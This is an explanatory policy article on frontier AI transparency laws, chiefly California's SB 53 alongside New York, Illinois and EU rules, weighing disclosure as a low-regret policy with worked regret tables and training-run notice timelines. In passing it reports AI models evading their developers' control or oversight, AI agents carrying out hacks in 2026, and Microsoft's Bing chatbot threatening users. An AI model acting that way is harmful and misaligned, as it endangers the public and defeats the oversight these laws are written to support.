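# Transparency and reporting mandates for frontier AI as a low-regret policy

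## What must AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Transparency and reporting mandates for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish certain information or give it to a government. California enacted the best known of them, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. Supporters often call such mandates a low-regret policy because they should impose little burden if AI progress slows down, and should still be worth having whether capabilities rise gradually or jump. John Bailey makes a version of this case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The strength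 of that argument depends on what the laws require, and their requirements differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers have mostly used a proxy, the amount of computation used to train the model on data. The three state laws all set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

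The few companies that can afford to train frontier models know a good deal about them that nobody else does. Before release, only the developer can test the model thoroughly, so only the developer knows what it can do and which safeguards failed. The developer may also have used the model for its own coding and research months earlier, which is called internal deployment, and any evidence that it misbehaved there is in the company's logs. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can question it and measure the answers, but they can't learn what happened during testing and internal deployment unless the company or an employee tells them.

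### Five kinds of duty

Developers may have to publish a standing safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a transparency report on each new model at release. They may also have to tell a government, usually in confidence, about large training runs, the risks from models in internal use, and incidents.

These five duties apply at different times. A developer can give notice of a training run before the model exists, but can report an incident only after something has gone wrong. A release report does not cover a model that the developer never releases. The reporting lag, the time between an event and someone able to act learning of it, therefore depends on which of the five duties a law contains. SB 53 contains four of them and omits the training-run notice.

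Whistleblower protection supports all five duties. Each relies on what the developer reports about itself, and employees who can contradict those reports without losing their jobs are one of the few checks on them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after a much stronger bill, SB 1047, that he carried through the California Legislature in 2024. According to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the means to shut a model down completely before training began. They would also have had to hire independent auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties would have run up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

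Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asking for regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and convened a group of experts to supply one. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, but Senator Scott Wiener built on its "trust, but verify" approach. Three weeks later, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced that SB 53 would now require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report their most critical incidents. The bill kept its existing whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing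 cluster.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law omitted the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, pre-training duties and audits. New York and Illinois both use the vetoed bill's 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also requires the yearly audit. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener called the choice of the narrower law a mistake after AI agents carried out hacks in 2026 that fell outside SB 53.

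### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a company can cross the threshold by building on an earlier model. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill places most of its requirements on large frontier developers, in practice a small number of companies.

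Nearly everything in the law turns on catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
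- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the death toll and one of the types of conduct, though some summaries of the law, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, present them as alternatives. The category is therefore much narrower than those summaries suggest. It excludes fraud, discrimination and ordinary product failures on a smaller scale.

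Large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in the statute). It must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability could become catastrophic, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight. The state sets no thresholds of its own, so a company could in principle satisfy this part of the law with a weak framework that covered the listed topics.

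The developer must also comply with its framework. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing such documents voluntarily, and SB 53 lets the state enforce the promises in them. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework, even to lower its own standards, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

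The transparency report is due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only basic product information: the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact them. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

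Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers a transparency report, however capable it is. The law addresses this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the public has no right to request them. The law requires summaries only of assessments a developer has made, and the developer's own framework determines when it makes them.

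Every frontier developer, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. These are a narrow class of events that mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office need only give the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it arose from internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office only has to review those from developers. It may pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to. In May 2026, the text of the incident section on Counsel Stack, a legal database,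 was the same as when Newsom signed it.

From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details aggregated and the companies anonymous. Since the original incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, this summary will probably be the public's first official account of them. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers, but only the Legislature can change them.

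Enforcement under SB 53 is light. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Violations include failing to publish or report, not following one's own framework, and making materially false statements about it. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must still report incidents within 15 days, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. The separate whistleblower chapter also covers smaller frontier developers, and employees can enforce it in court.

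### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required yearly audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 they replaced most of it with California's text. The amendment removed the deployment ban, the audit requirement and the section protecting whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two states' laws.

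Illinois kept closer to SB 1047. Its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The EU's rules are part of the AI Act, most of which regulates AI as a product, largely through the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. As the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out, general-purpose models don't fit that approach, so the Act treats them separately. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, can show compliance in other ways.

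| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
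| Safety framework | Public, yearly review | Public, yearly review | Public, yearly review | To the EU's AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable risk summaries | To the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Training-run notice | None | None | None | To the Commission within two weeks |
| Internal-use risk | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | No separate periodic report |
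| Incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Compliance audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party | None |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection | None in the act | Specific protection | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

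The state laws differ mostly in their procedures and administration. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, starts the 72-hour reporting period once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay reporting by putting off a firm conclusion. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already handles reports of cyber incidents from banks and insurers. According to Cooley, the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. It will publish yearly summaries of incidents starting in 2028. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and help pay for the office. These requirements are the closest the state laws come to a registration scheme, but they don't make developers disclose what they are training.

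Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read these on its premises without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The audit covers compliance with the framework, release-report and internal-use duties, including the quality of the developer's internal controls, but doesn't independently test whether a model is dangerous.

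The state laws require developers to publish the framework and the release report online. Under the EU's Code, developers give the fuller versions to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and the public may get a summary or nothing. The Act also goes beyond disclosure by requiring providers to evaluate their models and mitigate the risks they find. European regulators can therefore expect to hear about a model earlier than California's regulators and to be able to do more about it, but a researcher or journalist may well learn more from what developers publish to comply with California's law.

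The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the toughest common standard wherever they operate, which would give the three states something like national reach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

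### No federal law yet

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no counterpart to these laws. Two drafts from this year would create one, but both would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework in June that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, which is much further than any state has gone. The White House has been urging Congress to preempt the states since at least March.

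California chose disclosure over SB 1047, but it is now looking beyond disclosure. On 18 November, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Federal law could still override any of these measures. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one is ever adopted, in place of its own.

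## What would make a disclosure duty a low-regret policy?

In decision theory, regret has a stricter meaning than the everyday phrase "low-regret" suggests. When a government chooses a policy before it knows how AI will develop, its regret is the difference between the result of that policy and the result of the best policy for the circumstances that arose. A low-regret policy has small regret in every future that people think plausible. A policy that costs little can still have high regret if it fails to prevent a disaster that another policy would have prevented.

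The statistician Leonard Savage built a decision rule on this idea in 1951. Economists call it minimax regret. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) explains that the rule identifies the largest regret each action could lead to, then selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. The rule requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive for AI policy, where there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities.

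Savage's rule assumes that people eventually learn which future they were in. Bonanno considers the case where they don't. In his example, one action could leave a person $20 worse off than the best choice, while the largest regrets for the two alternatives are $9 and $12. The rule would normally reject that action, but it selects it if she will learn only how much money she received, because she would never discover that she had missed the $20. Similarly, a government that requires no disclosure from AI developers may never learn what the companies knew, and so may never realize that it chose badly. The fair comparison is with the policy that would have worked best, whether or not anyone finds out.

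In a 2003 RAND book, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes adapted regret to long-term planning for problems such as climate change, where experts can't supply reliable probabilities and each side tends to pick the ones that suit its case. They call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of plausible futures and under different views of what counts as a good result. They prefer this looser standard to minimax regret, which requires the smallest worst-case regret, partly because minimax regret can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster and because people can manipulate the outcome by lying about how much weight they give each future.

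Robust strategies usually adapt. Planners take some steps now, watch for signs of which future is arriving, and decide in advance how they will respond. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) tested a Southern California water agency's long-range plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and technology. The plan missed its cost target in nearly 120 of them. They then kept the same near-term projects but assumed that the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action whenever the gap passed a preset size. The number of failures fell to about 30.

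A disclosure duty resembles the five-yearly check in the water plan. That plan also had a preset response, but SB 53 sets no level of capability at which the state must act. The RAND researchers warn that decision-makers sometimes "feign adaptivity to delay hard choices", and a legislature that collects reports with no plan for using them could be doing that.

### Better than nothing, or better than the alternatives?

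People who call disclosure low-regret may be making the weak claim that, in every future, disclosure is better than no rule. Or they may be making the strong claim that disclosure has the smallest worst-case regret of all the options, including stricter ones such as licensing, under which a developer would need government approval before releasing a model.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the claims differ. Each number is the total loss to society in one future, including harm from AI, the expense of compliance, and the benefits people miss when a rule delays a useful product. In a plateau, AI progress stalls. Under gradual progress, capabilities rise along a trend that people can extrapolate. Under sudden progress, they rise much faster than the trend or appear without warning.

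| Policy | Plateau | Gradual progress | Sudden progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Loss 0, regret 0 | Loss 12, regret 8 | Loss 40, regret 25 | 25 |
| Disclosure | Loss 1, regret 1 | Loss 4, regret 0 | Loss 30, regret 15 | 15 |
| Licensing | Loss 10, regret 10 | Loss 8, regret 4 | Loss 15, regret 0 | 10 |

A policy's regret in each future is its loss minus the smallest loss in that column. If progress is sudden, licensing has the smallest loss, 15, so disclosure, with a loss of 30, has a regret of 15. Licensing's largest regret is only 10, in a plateau, where it delays harmless products for no benefit. Licensing therefore wins under Savage's rule, although disclosure imposes very little burden and does much better than no rule in two of the three futures.

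The weak claim is strictly false, because disclosure costs 1 in a plateau and having no rule costs nothing. Any duty with a compliance cost would make the claim false in the same way. Supporters can still defend nearly the same claim, that disclosure is slightly worse than no rule in one future and much better in the others.

Regret also depends on which options are available. If the table left out licensing, disclosure would be the best policy for sudden progress, and its largest regret would fall from 15 to 1, while the largest regret for no rule would be 10. A supporter who compares disclosure only with doing nothing will therefore find it low-regret almost automatically. Leaving out licensing is reasonable if no legislature would ever pass it, but that is harder to assume given the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

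Now suppose disclosure leads someone to act in time. For example, a developer might report a jump in a model's hacking ability, and power grid and hospital operators might fix their systems before the model goes on sale. If that cuts the sudden-progress loss from 30 to 18, disclosure's regrets become 1, 0 and 3. Its largest regret is then 3, compared with 10 for licensing and 25 for no rule, so the strong claim is true.

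Disclosure and licensing have the same largest regret when disclosure's sudden-progress loss is 25, which is licensing's loss of 15 plus its largest regret of 10. To do better than licensing, disclosure has to prevent more than 15 of the 40 units of loss that a sudden jump would cause with no rule in place. In the original table it prevents 10. The break-even point also depends on licensing's loss in a plateau. If that loss were 20 instead of 10, the break-even point would be 35, and disclosure would do better even at its original loss of 30. The strong claim therefore depends on how often information leads to timely action and on how much damage licensing would do if the danger never came.

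Someone willing to assign probabilities to the three futures can instead compare the average loss from each policy, weighted by those probabilities. With the original numbers, disclosure has a lower average loss than no rule for anyone who puts the chance of a plateau below about 89%. It also has a lower average loss than licensing for anyone who puts the chance of sudden progress below about 21%, and a higher one for anyone who puts it above 37.5%. In between, the answer depends on how likely a plateau is. Lempert and colleagues call it running the analysis "backward" to work out what a person would have to believe to prefer one option to another. People with very different forecasts can agree that disclosure is better than no rule, but they will not all agree that it is better than licensing.

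Averaging also avoids the weakness that the RAND researchers describe in Savage's minimax regret rule. In the table, disclosure loses to licensing only because of the sudden-progress column, and under that rule it would still lose if the chance of sudden progress were one in a million.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest argument for the low-regret view in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate well later. They argue that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Governments can't know what such systems will be able to do, and they need years to hire experts and learn to handle sensitive information. If they wait until the need is obvious, it will probably be too late for a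 proportionate response.

Information is near the top of their list. They want both published documents, which academics and civil society can check, and confidential reports, which can cover trade secrets and security details. They think a government needs to start early because its staff learn by doing the work. They would rather send the more sensitive reports to a federal agency because they think state governments can't handle them securely. The next step would be independent audits, which they admit are somewhat more burdensome.

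Winter and Bullock call the burden of their whole program on companies "negligible" and say that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration was equivalent to about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stopped. In the terms of the example, they claim that disclosure's plateau loss is close to zero and that its sudden-progress loss is well below 30, because a better-informed government will respond better.

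The estimate for sudden progress is much harder to support than the one for a plateau. An option has value only if somebody exercises it at the right time, and collecting information doesn't settle who will do so or on what evidence. Winter and Bullock say that preparation may stop being enough if dangerous systems are imminent, and that governments may then need substantive rules. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) defends only the weak claim, that the strategy is preferable to the status quo under most worldviews. He concedes that someone confident in the benefits of strict regulation could reasonably ask for more.

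### Agreement between opposing forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from nearly the opposite expectation but recommend several of the same measures. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity, a technology that takes time to spread because factories and offices have to reorganize around it. They reject attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price car policies from records of many past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from known rules, but forecasters of AI risk have neither such records nor known rules.

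They favor policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They call a group of measures "no regret", including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The group also includes research funding and stronger technical defenses, so they don't present disclosure as sufficient by itself.

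Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the numbers that favor licensing. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers would be hard to enforce, would reduce competition, and would leave society dependent on a few models whose flaws attackers could exploit everywhere at once. They think it could make catastrophe more likely in the long run. If licensing's loss under sudden progress were 25 rather than 15, and disclosure's loss stayed at 30, disclosure's regret there would be only 5, and its worst-case regret would be smaller than licensing's. The strong claim can therefore be true if licensing works badly enough, even if disclosure works no better.

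*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) criticizes drastic measures. Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, summarizes their complaint as being that such measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. The last two points concern liberty and legitimacy, which are hard to capture in a table of losses. Readers who give them great weight will prefer disclosure to licensing at almost any break-even point.

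An earlier agreement came from two people who had just argued over SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, still disagreed about the bill when they wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They agreed that nobody knew whether the next decade of AI would resemble the arrival of the word processor or of a new and more intelligent species. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and proposed four measures:

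- Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model, without saying how they had achieved it. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
- They would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions and without any need for official approval.
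- Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have legal protection, on the lines of SB 1047.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce a new capability when they first see it. Such a requirement would do the most to shorten the reporting lag, and so to reduce the loss under a disclosure policy if progress is sudden.

Ball and Kokotajlo gave another reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on a forecast. Citizens can't deliberate about a technology if they don't know what companies are building, and if only a few executives and officials knew of a very powerful system, they would hold a kind of power that doesn't fit a republic. People who accept this will count disclosure as a benefit even if AI progress plateaus, perhaps enough to offset its cost.

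When people who expect different futures support the same policy, that is evidence that the policy is robust in RAND's sense. But supporters of disclosure don't all want companies to disclose the same things. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, in Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), dismiss the story of a runaway superintelligence and ask for fuller disclosure of ordinary commercial risks to investors and the public. Narayanan and Kapoor want better information about how people use AI and how it fails. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk, so it would produce little of the information any of these four want. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the law will help less than the broad support for "transparency" implies, and a loss of 4 under gradual progress may be too low.

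### Rules that produce evidence

Governments often hesitate to regulate AI because the evidence of severe harm is thin. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models addressed this problem by citing the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*, which an expert panel wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could then make it too late to reduce the risk.

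The Working Group recommended rules that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. It noted that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that some evidence supports each view. A legislature can require disclosure without deciding which view is right.

That answers the dilemma well if progress is gradual, because each year's reports can inform the next year's rules. It works less well for a sudden leap, which is the case that makes the dilemma severe. It takes time for the rules to generate evidence, and then for legislators to use it.

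The Working Group also concluded that governments should use the AI industry's expertise and have independent parties check its safety claims. Supporters of disclosure sometimes leave out this second condition. The Working Group's motto was "trust but verify", and it based the need to verify on the history of tobacco and oil, where companies hid evidence of harm from the public or misrepresented it. It was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. California's SB 53 requires no independent check, while Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the Working Group's argument supports the Illinois law better than California's.

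In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to keep records or assess risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to provide a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

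Casper and colleagues base their case partly on companies' control of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its release in 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. They also point to legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could later obtain the documents. A company that follows this advice will know less about its own products, and so will everyone else. A duty to document risks would stop companies from staying silent, and the prospect of outside scrutiny may make them more careful, which could reduce harm even before officials read the reports.

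Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, and incident reporting. They consider the burden of covering too many companies practically negligible, since the worst result of a badly drawn threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration but less so for the whole list, because independent assessments of every frontier model would take far more time and money than filling in a form.

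### Too weak, or too expensive

One objection is that disclosure prevents nothing by itself. A developer can publish a careful account of a dangerous model and still release the model, as long as it complies with a framework that it wrote. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025), Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends disclosure because it is lighter than telling companies what to do, but he also complains that companies evaluate their own work. In the same article, Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker in AI safety, expected companies to break their own safety policies, at least in spirit, if serious risks arrived within a few years, because they wouldn't have time to prepare.

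Gaps in the law add to the problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) warns that even the EU's duty to report incidents has important limits and could leave serious events unreported. All these doubts suggest a sudden-progress loss of 30 or more, and at that level licensing wins in the example. Evidence, not decision theory, has to show whether information has led anyone to act, in AI or in other industries.

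Disclosure could also be counterproductive if it replaced stronger regulation, since a legislature that has passed a transparency law may feel that it has dealt with AI. As an example of how to avoid this, the RAND researchers say that a study of a building project's environmental impact wins the most support when both sides believe its conclusions will decide whether the building goes ahead. Disclosure would likewise be a stable compromise if companies and their critics both expected alarming reports to lead to stricter rules and reassuring ones to prevent them. None of the state laws ties future rules to what the reports show.

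The opposite objection is that disclosure is costly. Companies have to pay lawyers and safety staff to write the documents for several governments with different deadlines. Publication may give away trade secrets. Winter and Bullock concede that reporting duties could hold back innovation if they became too onerous. The actual cost is again a matter for evidence, but the example shows how much room there is for error. If disclosure leads to timely action and the duties' cost rises equally in every future, that cost could go from 1 to 8 before disclosure's worst-case regret matched that of licensing. If the only alternative were no rule, the cost could rise to 11.5.

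Libertarian critics worry more about what governments will do with the information. Bullock describes their objection as a fear that disclosure gives the government a hammer and a promise that it won't imagine nails. He says he can't rule out abuse and relies on elected officials to prevent it. Casper and colleagues reply that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. That reply assumes that officials read the evidence well. An official who panicked over a frightening but harmless test result could impose the costs of licensing in a plateau, where the loss from disclosure would then be much closer to 10 than to 1.

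A legislature that tries to answer one of these objections will usually strengthen the other. Audits, shorter deadlines and automatic responses would make timely action more likely, but each would add to the cost or to the government's power. Leaving them out keeps the burden small, but gives less reason to expect that anyone will act before a sudden jump causes damage.

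## What does a report on a large training run tell a government?

A notice about a training run is the earliest information a government can get about a new model. SB 53 doesn't require one, although it uses computation to decide which developers it covers. The United States came close to requiring notices nationally in 2024, and the European Union has required them since August 2025.

### The American rule that never took effect

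President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports and records from companies to study whether American industry can support national defense. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed an ongoing reporting requirement in the Federal Register, titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

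A company would have emailed the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. The bureau counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. After receiving the email, the bureau would have sent the company questions about the training, the security around it, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behavior. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

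Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report those clusters, even if they trained no models on them. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

The bureau would have kept the answers confidential. Because of its legal basis, the proposal was largely about defense supply. Officials wanted to know whether the defense industry could rely on the new models, whether the government should stimulate their development, and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons. The proposal gave the bureau no power to delay or stop a run.

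President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. No federal duty has replaced it.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations for training a model. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the second trigger. Training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

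The notice must include the estimated amount of computation and how the provider estimated it, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Providers send it to the AI Office through a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They can argue in the notice that their model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk, or a smaller one that matches the most advanced models in capability or impact.

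A developer that plans to sell a model must notify the Commission while training it, but the duty may not apply if the developer plans to keep the model for its own research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to 虎嗅's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise describes the duty as covering models that companies intend to place on the EU market. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

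Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the duty. For models already on the market when the duty began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a developer knows, and what it can report

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the Commission's research center, estimates when a provider "knows" that a run will pass the threshold. Its timings are rough because there was little public information and the study relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

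| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most computing power available |
| Architecture design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, rough size and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and a better estimate of computation |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips reserved for the run |
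| End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | The actual total |

Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth stage, because by then the estimate is reliable and the developer hasn't yet spent most of the money. Elsewhere in the study they suggest a moment as early as three or four weeks before training. The difference matters because developers have two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer that became certain two weeks before the start and used all the time allowed would notify the Commission on the day training began. Officials would still have two to six months to prepare before the model existed.

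The American proposal could have given the government up to six months' notice before a training run started. But a company that decided on a run just after a quarterly reporting date and started quickly could have been training for almost three months before its next notice was due.

Most of this information takes little work to produce, since no company commits tens of thousands of chips without a detailed plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work. That is more than the occasional email Winter and Bullock compare the rule to, probably because most of the work would have gone into answering the bureau's questions.

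### Checking the figures

One way to estimate the size of a run is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieved. A run that would take 116 days at peak speed takes 290 days at 40% of it.

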